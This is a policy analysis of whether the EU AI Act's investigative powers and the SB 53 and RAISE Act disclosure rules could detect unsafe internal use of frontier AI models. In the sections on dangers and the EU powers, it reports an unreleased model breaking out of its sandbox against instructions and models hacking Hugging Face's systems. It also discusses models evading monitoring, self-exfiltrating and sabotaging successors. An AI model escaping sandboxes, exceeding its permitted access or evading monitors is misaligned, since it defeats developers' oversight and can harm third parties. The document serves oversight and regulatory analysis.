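# Detecting unsafe internal AI use before release: the EU AI Office's investigative powers and the disclosure laws of California and New York

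## What internal use is and what detecting it would require

Internal use is a developer's use of its own AI model inside the company before release, whether or not it later releases the model. Much of the literature calls this internal deployment, which Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defined as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. The practice matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use these models in their own software work and research for weeks or months before customers get access, and some may never reach customers.

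The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the power to demand documents from developers and test their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on what developers report about themselves. People who study these laws disagree about whether any of them would let a public authority discover unsafe internal use, or research that AI has sped up to a dangerous pace, before a model is released.

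### From training to release

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust over weeks or months. The model first learns to predict text and other data. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers also train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and test successive versions for useful and dangerous abilities. A model can become highly capable before the safety work is finished. OpenAI gives this as one difference between its research settings and those in which customers use its products (*Securing our frontier model training environment*, 2026).

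OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should not let it reach the internet or the company's other systems. In internal deployment, employees use the model for ordinary work outside the sandbox, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. In external deployment, the company releases the model to customers. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It treats the move out of the sandbox as a large change in risk because the model can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run everything else.

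Internal use includes both research on a model and use of the model by staff, and the two can overlap. For example, a model that designs experiments for its successor is being studied and used for work at the same time.

The length of the period before release varies considerably. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper cites three weeks for GPT-5, but that is how long METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access before the launch, and OpenAI's own testing may have begun earlier. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April and released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic did not plan a general release, on the grounds that the model's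 skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws would help attackers.

There may be more such cases. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that staff at both companies doubt whether their strongest models can ever be released safely. A law that applies only after a model's release could therefore never cover these models.

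### Why this stage can be dangerous

An internal model often runs with fewer restrictions than the product later sold to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which are built to comply with any request and used for research. The paper also contrasts a public chatbot, which cannot change code on the developer's servers, with an internal research system, which may write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, sometimes with little human oversight of the overall process.

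Such a model may escape its test environment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which staff had told an unreleased model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack. The public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post results to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the results to GitHub. The account does not suggest that the model had a larger plan; earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of failure, and the company paused internal access until it had built new safeguards. In a more serious case that month, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, which was one reason the company halted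 some of its training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

Theft is another danger. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and train away its refusals. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call internal models a prime target for hostile states and think the industry's security is probably too weak to stop them. But the later guide by Delaney and colleagues says an internal model is likely no easier for an outside hacker to steal than a released one, and it focuses on insiders instead. An employee or contractor with privileged access could take the weights, and a model could in principle copy itself out. The guide also warns of sabotage. For instance,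 a model could corrupt the training data or safety tests of the next generation, and the damage could build up over several generations before anyone noticed.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do a large share of the work of building better AI systems, is a different sort of danger because it need not involve any accident or crime. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Safety work does not automatically speed up when capabilities research does. People still have to read test results,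 argue about what they mean and decide whether to go on, and a developer that makes a year's progress in six months has half as long to do this at each level of capability.

A company whose model speeds up its research also has a reason to withhold that model from competitors, as Delaney and colleagues point out. Withholding it would widen the gap between what the public can examine and what the company is using. Even the public models are becoming difficult to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

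### The three laws and their dates

The AI Act is a general law on AI with a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable of these, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce dangers to society at large. These duties applied from August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that the AI Office could only engage informally with providers until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them, backed by fines.

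California's and New York's disclosure laws work mainly by making developers publish or report information about themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it applied from January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

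Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The final version uses California's thresholds and much of its wording, and sends the reports to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Descriptions from 2025 are therefore out of date. They mention fines of up to $30 million, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives a maximum of $3 million under the amended text. The law applies only from 1 January 2027, so for now it can be judged only by its wording and by California's experience with similar provisions.

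### Detection, prevention and punishment

Here, detecting a danger means that a public authority learns the facts while the danger still exists. Preventing a danger means making it less likely or stopping it, for example with a better sandbox. Punishment comes afterwards, usually as a fine. One can happen without another. OpenAI's own monitoring found the failures it described in July 2026, and the company fixed them and then told the public. Its account doesn't mention a regulator. An authority may also detect a danger that it has no power to stop, or fine a company for something the press has already reported.

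The power to punish can improve the information that detection depends on, because a developer that expects a heavy fine for a false report has more reason to write a true one. But a large maximum fine is poor evidence that the authority will detect unsafe internal use.

### The four conditions of detection

Detection depends on four conditions: coverage, signal, evidence and time. In food inspection, for example, an inspector can catch spoiled meat in a restaurant kitchen only if food law applies there, a complaint or scheduled visit prompts an inspection, the inspector can open the refrigerator and take its temperature, and all this happens before the meat is served. An inspector who sees only the owner's logbook learns less, and one who arrives a week late may find that customers have already fallen ill.

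A law covers an AI model when it applies to the developer, the model and the particular use. Product law traditionally begins with a sale. Many duties in the AI Act likewise depend on the provider placing the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. A model that only employees use may never be placed on the market. The California and New York laws expressly refer to internal use, but only for models above their computing threshold.

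A signal is anything that tells the authority there is something to investigate. Released models produce many signals because users complain, researchers test them, journalists write about them and competitors compare them. Internal use produces none of these, and Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Without voluntary disclosure, the authority has to rely on a compulsory report, an employee who speaks up, or an accident large enough for outsiders to notice. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before testing starts.

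Evidence means access to the facts that would settle the matter, which may differ from those a developer reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that there is no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models, so two companies could describe the same practice quite differently. Access does not remove every doubt. METR saw a great deal of confidential material at Anthropic, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to put it together.

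Timing is the hardest condition to state in general, because the dangers develop at different speeds. No agency will catch an escape that takes an hour; at best it can find the weak sandbox beforehand. Once a model has been stolen, there is little an agency can do. Automated research unfolds over months, but by speeding up progress it also makes an agency's information go out of date sooner. If progress doubles in speed, a quarterly report covers as much change as a half-yearly report did before.

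There are three views on which arrangement could meet these conditions. Supporters of the European approach hold that only an authority able to demand documents and test models itself can find what a developer has missed or would rather not report. Others put more trust in the state laws because they explicitly name internal use and require regular reports on it, so the authority hears from developers before it suspects anything in particular. A third group thinks neither arrangement is sufficient unless outsiders have standing access to the models and records inside the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI granted similar access for a few weeks in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

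## The case for the EU's power to demand documents and test models

A developer that reports on itself chooses what to test, what to record and how much detail to give. Supporters of the European approach want an authority that can ask its own questions, run its own tests and penalise developers that refuse to cooperate. Christoph considers the AI Office's powers to do this among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

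Suppose a developer lets an unreleased model write and run code across its research computers, and assures the AI Office that a monitoring program catches anything dangerous. The AI Office could demand the results of the company's tests of that program. If the company's answer was incomplete, the AI Office could get access to the model for its own experts, who would try to make it evade the monitoring. An authority that only receives reports could not test the company's assurance itself. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model before its release, but this example assumes that it does.

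The powers are in Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act, whose current text the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk. They range from voluntary talks to fines, and the AI Office can sometimes skip steps in between.

### Structured dialogue

The AI Office's mildest tool is a structured dialogue, which it may open with a company before requesting information, requesting access to a model or requiring safety measures. For a dialogue about access, *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lists as subjects the company's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing that risk. These are largely the facts an outsider would want to know about internal use.

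The European Commission has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers since August 2025. It describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office may turn to its formal powers where they are not enough.

In talks with the AI Office, an engineer can explain in an hour how a monitoring system works, while a lawyer's written answer might take weeks and explain less. The talks also help the AI Office learn which records exist, so it can later request them by name. But the Act provides no penalty for declining to take part, so a company's main reason to be open is that a formal request may follow.

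### Requests for information

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must already draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess whether they are complying with the Act. Article 53 requires technical documentation for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including risk assessment, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents.

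The case for compulsory access rests heavily on the Commission's power to request additional information. The wording is broad enough to include test results that a company left out of its own report, records of actions that a monitoring system blocked, or a list of the tools and accounts that staff have given to a model. A company that omits such facts from a voluntary statement may have broken no rule, but if it omits them when the Commission has requested them, the Commission can fine it for supplying incomplete information. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

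OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October 2026. This supports the argument that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps that an authority needs some way to fill. It is weaker evidence that the AI Office can discover an unknown danger, because both companies had already made the incidents public.

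A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The AI Office therefore needs some idea of what it is looking for. It can begin with a general question, such as which models employees use for research and what those models can access, and then ask for records about a particular model. Even the general question must serve to assess compliance with the Act, and the company itself searches for the information. Article 91 also applies only to the provider and its representative, so the Commission cannot use it to question a former employee or the cloud company that runs the provider's computers.

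### The two grounds for testing a model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk category to investigate its systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The AI Office can test a model for compliance only after it has requested information and found the answer insufficient. It can investigate systemic risk without taking those steps or suspecting a breach of the law. It also doesn't need to wait for an alert from the panel, because the words "in particular" make the alert only an example of a reason to act. This matters for internal use because the AI Office could go directly to an evaluation if a model's abilities rose suddenly, although it would have to explain why the risk was one for the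 EU as a whole.

In either case the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It may request access to the model through an API (the interface other software uses to send requests to the model) or through further technical means, including source code. The request must state its purpose and reasons, so the company learns roughly what the AI Office suspects before testing begins. The company might then tighten its monitoring or withdraw a risky version from staff, which would reduce the danger but make it harder to establish how the company had been using the model.

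### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms, and at least 80% must come from the EU and its closest partner countries (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The alert must identify a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel may include information it has gathered on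 its own initiative, so its members can draw on published research or what they hear from colleagues in the field.

A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), on the legal site Springlex. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a company a request for information if one third of the members, or 20 people, approve. They must show that the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work, and the AI Office may refuse.

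These rules give the AI Office a source of warnings that is independent of the company under suspicion. Their value for detecting unsafe internal use is less certain, because the experts have no access of their own to a developer's models or records, and a model that only employees use leaves few traces for outsiders to study. Experts who suspect a problem but lack the facts to support their suspicion need the AI Office's help to get them. An alert also doesn't oblige the Commission to use its powers, and if it chooses to, it must first inform the AI Board, in which the member states are represented.

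### What access to a model includes

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, provides the details. It is the best support for the view that the AI Office could find what a company has missed.

The regulation lets the Commission ask for much more than access through an API, where an evaluator sends questions to a model and reads the answers, much as a customer does. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, which would let evaluators run the model on their own computers, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and examine its internal calculations. It may also ask for source code and for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. With access to the infrastructure, evaluators could check whether a supposedly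 closed test environment has a route to the internet. They may also inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it, for example by stopping a model halfway through a task and altering the information it is working from.

Under the regulation, access may also include every level that the company grants its employees, and can go beyond those levels. This may be the most important provision for internal use. An evaluator who saw only the customer version could conclude that a model refuses dangerous requests, while the company's researchers were using a "helpful-only" version that doesn't. The regulation also lists "internal access" without defining it. A broad reading would let evaluators work inside the company's computing environment, with the same tools and permissions as staff.

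Several provisions make it harder for a company to comply in form only. The Commission can set a deadline for access and minimum standards for its speed and capacity, which matter because a serious evaluation may involve many thousands of runs. The company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. It would presumably have to switch off a filter that hid the ability being tested, for example. When a company shares information continuously through an API, the Commission decides how the sharing works and how long it lasts. The regulation thus allows for data to arrive in near real time, but it creates no general duty to supply data that way.

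The Commission may also require a company to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions could infer the AI Office's concerns and train the next version of the model to do well on those questions. Disabling logs also creates a security risk, because companies use them to detect intruders, and a thief could exploit an account that can reach the weights without leaving a record. The regulation partly addresses this risk by requiring appointed experts to maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. The regulation does not include trade secrecy among the grounds for refusing access.

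The experts must be independent of the companies. When choosing them, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, management and staff, as well as any contract with the provider concerned or another provider during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule an expert out, but the requirement could complicate the search for evaluators, since organisations that have tested unreleased models usually did so under agreements with developers. The Commission can draw on a standing list or directly appoint members of the scientific panel, so it does not need a new selection procedure each time. A company may send reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the choice.

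The Commission may request all of this access, but each request has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation it serves. An investigation into whether a model gives dangerous biological advice might not justify a demand for the weights. A company that thought a request excessive could challenge it in court.

### Urgent orders before an investigation

The Commission can request information and test models without first opening formal proceedings. The implementing regulation also allows it to order interim measures without first opening proceedings or completing an evaluation. To order these measures, it needs an urgent reason, such as a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

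The regulation's one example of an interim measure is preventing a company from making a model available on the market. That would not affect a model that staff already use. The word "including" before the example suggests that other orders are possible, perhaps one to disconnect a model from the company's internal systems. The legal basis may be vulnerable, however. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, and the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A company could argue that the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to create a new power to halt an activity before such proceedings begin.

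### Required measures

If an investigation finds a problem, *Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set documentation duties and require providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. If an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

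Article 93's provision on compliance leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. This makes the evaluation more important for addressing unsafe internal use than it first appears. If the AI Office learned from documents alone that a company was running a dangerous model with poor monitoring, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could use Article 93 to require better monitoring as a way of reducing systemic risk. Restriction, withdrawal and recall do not require a prior evaluation, but they concern the supply of a model to others and fit poorly with one that the company has never supplied.

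The Commission can resolve a case faster if the company cooperates. During a structured dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often change their behaviour to end a case without a formal finding against them. A developer might, for example, promise to keep a model off the internet until an outside party has tested its sandbox. The AI Office would get a result sooner, but it might learn less because it would have less reason to complete its investigation.

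### What the Commission can fine

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, lists four kinds of conduct for which the Commission may fine a provider:

- breaking the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

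Before fining a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings, and hear its response, for which the implementing regulation allows at least 21 days. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Further investigative steps can restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A provider that gives a false answer about internal use in 2026 could therefore still be fined if the truth comes out well after the model is obsolete.

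All four carry the same maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that refuse information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The equal maximum strengthens the case for the powers, because a company with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to refuse if refusal carried a smaller fine than a breach of the safety rules.

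Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers some evidence that such powers influence companies before any fine is imposed. The law's main duties for the largest platforms applied from August 2023. Within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and pursuing specific failures, though he does not measure the change. The Commission's staff also had long experience of investigating companies under competition law, whereas testing a frontier model is a newer skill that few independent evaluators have.

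### Where the wording weakens the case

Before evaluating a model on either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board. The Board cannot veto the evaluation, but Article 92 sets no deadline for the consultation. The AI Office can prepare its request in the meantime, so the consultation need not delay it much if the Board responds promptly. But even a few days' delay could matter if the danger comes from a model with a weak sandbox.

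A larger limitation is that Article 92 gives access to a model, while unsafe internal use also depends on people and working practices. Testing can show that a model is able to get round a monitoring program, but not that employees had reported this three weeks earlier and a manager told them to carry on. Emails, meeting notes and other records of this are available only through Article 91, which relies on the company to find and hand over the documents. Access to the hosting infrastructure may reveal some of the model's past activity, but the regulation permits access to the elements of the model that the evaluation needs and does not authorise a search of the company's files.

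Articles 91 to 93 do not allow officials to enter a company's offices or to require employees to answer questions. Staff may speak during a structured dialogue, but the company can choose who attends. The articles also give the AI Office no express power to order a company to preserve records, so records deleted in the ordinary course of business before a request arrives may be gone.

### On-site inspections under the amended Act

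The AI Office can now inspect premises, but for a different purpose. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, added *Article 75a*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its AI Act site. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, seal rooms, and ask staff for explanations and record their answers. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call in the police where appropriate. The AI Office can also order companies to keep data and documents.

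These powers concern AI systems, which are the working products built around AI models. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that includes a model, an interface and various tools. *Article 75*, in the European Commission's edition, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. It also covers systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include certain systems used by police and financial institutions.

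The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, place general-purpose models under Article 88, in the same part of the Act as the powers to request information and evaluate models. Article 75a is in another part, and it permits inspections for the AI Office's tasks under that part. Parliament and the Council could have added inspections to the rules on models, but the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leave Articles 90 to 93 and 101 unchanged.

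An inspection might still reach internal use indirectly. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. A coding assistant that a developer builds on its own model and gives to employees in Dublin could meet that definition. The AI Office could then inspect the Dublin office if it suspected that the assistant broke the rules for AI systems. Article 75a lets officials use what they find only for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, so they could arguably pass evidence about the underlying model to colleagues who enforce the rules on models.

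This route is narrow. The strictest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, which would not normally include an assistant for programmers or AI researchers. The AI Office would therefore struggle to name a rule that the assistant had broken, and it could not properly use a pretext to search for evidence about a model. The Act also excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research. The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, and Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco. Article 75a does allow remote inspections and the examination of data on any medium, but the courts would have to decide whether this includes files in California that an employee can open in Dublin.

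The Digital Services Act gives the Commission wider investigative powers than the AI Act does. Article 69 allows it to inspect the premises of the largest platforms and search engines, demand explanations of their algorithms and data handling, and question staff. A separate provision lets it interview anyone who agrees to speak. These powers exist to enforce the Digital Services Act, so an inspector could not use them to enter Google's premises and investigate an unreleased Gemini model. According to the Omnibus recitals, the authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

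| Power of the Commission | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under Article 75 | Largest platforms and search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obtain technical access | Yes, potentially including weights | Yes, to the system | Yes, to databases and algorithms |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Question staff during an inspection | No | Yes | Yes |
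| Order a company to keep records | No express power | Yes | Yes |

The rules for systems also deal better with continued resistance. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day, on an operator that refuses an inspection or does not answer a binding request. Article 101 mentions such payments when explaining how to set a penalty, but contains no rule for imposing them on model providers. A developer that refuses to give the AI Office access to its model may therefore face a single large fine after a procedure, rather than payments that grow until it complies.

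### Whether the AI Office has tested a model

The Commission appears not to have used its power to evaluate models in the two cases where it had most reason to. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. The article appeared on 6 December 2026, four months after the power became available.

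The statement does not cover other providers. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so it could have tested another company's model without the public knowing. But there is no public example of a developer handing over weights, switching off its logs or giving EU evaluators the access its employees have. Because the Commission has not evaluated OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, it cannot yet use Article 93 to require either company to reduce a systemic risk.

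## The case for the reporting duties of California and New York

The laws of California and New York require large developers to report on internal use at regular intervals, even if no official suspects a problem. Supporters see this as the laws' main advantage over the AI Office's powers, which produce information only when the Office asks for it.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. AI changes so quickly that early rules may turn out to be wrong, but waiting could expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 therefore leaves the design of precautions to companies, which have much of the technical knowledge, and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later.

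The California and New York laws both explicitly mention internal use, so a developer cannot argue that its duties begin only when it has a product to sell. Both laws also let the state's attorney general seek penalties for misleading statements.

### Internal use in the published framework

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced by the legal archive AGORA, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

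The framework has ten required topics. Three of them directly concern models that the developer has not released:

- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company
- how it protects unreleased weights from tampering or theft, including by its own staff
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms for overseeing it

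The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, lists the same topics as California's law but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, a phrase California's law omits.

Developers must also comply with their frameworks. Suppose a company promises in its framework that no employee will use a new model for research until a security team has tested the sandbox. If a manager skips the test to meet a deadline, the company has broken the law, even if nothing goes wrong and it never releases the model. The attorney general can therefore enforce a specific safety measure without the legislature having to write it into law.

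The company chooses what to promise, however. A committee analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might advise a client to promise less. Publication discourages this somewhat, because researchers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks, and a company that drops a promise has to justify the change publicly.

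A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what it has removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator with the power to demand documents could therefore obtain the removed passages long after the company had stopped using the model.

### The internal-use summary

In California, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It must tell Cal OES the schedule in writing but does not need the agency's approval.

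California's public records law does not apply to the summaries, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A company can therefore describe a weakness in its sandbox without alerting competitors or hackers. But outside researchers cannot see the summaries either, so they cannot point out that an assessment rests on a poor test.

Regular reports can be useful even when each one is uneventful. If a developer's spring summary described a model that drafts code for engineers to check, and its autumn summary described one that launches training runs on its own, an attentive official would notice the change without an accident or a leak. To get the same information through formal requests, an authority would have to think to ask both times.

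Three months is a long interval for some dangers, though. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a model could go from first internal use to release between two summaries. The summary also doesn't have to cover every aspect of internal use. Faster AI research is not in itself a catastrophic risk under the definition, so a developer whose model had doubled the pace of its research would have to include that only if it were part of an assessment of, for example, the risk of losing control of a model.

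### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Between summaries, developers must report critical safety incidents, which are mainly events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. California developers must report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering an incident, while New York requires a report within 72 hours to the new office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

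The two ordinary deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a company still debating whether an event met the definition could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. On a natural reading, the earlier of the two counts, which would make it harder for a company to delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion.

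An incident report must give the date of the incident, describe it briefly, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it was associated with internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, so if a model attacks a company's systems, that company can in principle alert the state directly.

Either state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own. New York would still receive a copy of each report when the federal authorities did. California's SB 53 does not require this, so if Cal OES approved a federal standard under which reports went only to federal authorities, it could lose its own source of warnings.

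### False statements and penalties

In both states, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban extends beyond official filings, such as internal-use summaries, and could apply to a blog post, testimony to a legislature or an executive's answer to a journalist. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

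This partly answers the objection that developers are assessing their own work. A company could be sued if it told Cal OES that its monitoring caught every dangerous action when its own tests had shown otherwise. But somebody outside the company would first have to learn about the tests. An employee could tell them, and California forbids retaliation against staff who report dangers or violations to the attorney general, if those staff are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of staff who qualify.

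California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states the attorney general must bring a civil action to recover these sums, and may do so when a large developer:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a prohibited statement
- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

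Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements too, but the penalty provisions apply only to large ones.

### What New York adds

The DFS office is part of the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

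The office can write rules to implement the law, including new reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require every internal-use summary to list the models that staff are using, the tools those models can reach and the latest test results. Cal OES has no comparable power. It can make rules about which federal standards to accept, but it would need new legislation to prescribe the contents of a summary.

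In New York, a developer also needs the office's agreement to report less often than every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking for this, so the office can expect such requests.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, on Public.Law, requires the statement to list the company's names, main address, New York offices, major owners and three contacts. The first contact must receive inquiries from the office and other authorities. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information.

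Most of this information has little to do with safety. However, the duty covers developing a model as well as releasing one, so the office should know which large developers are working in the state before they have a product. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", which might let the office add questions about internal models.

The developers share the cost of running the office, and charging them for its expenses is the only assessment of developers that the enacted text has the office make. Government Technology, a public-sector news outlet, wrote that the office would "assess large frontier developers", which could wrongly suggest safety inspections.

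| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 |
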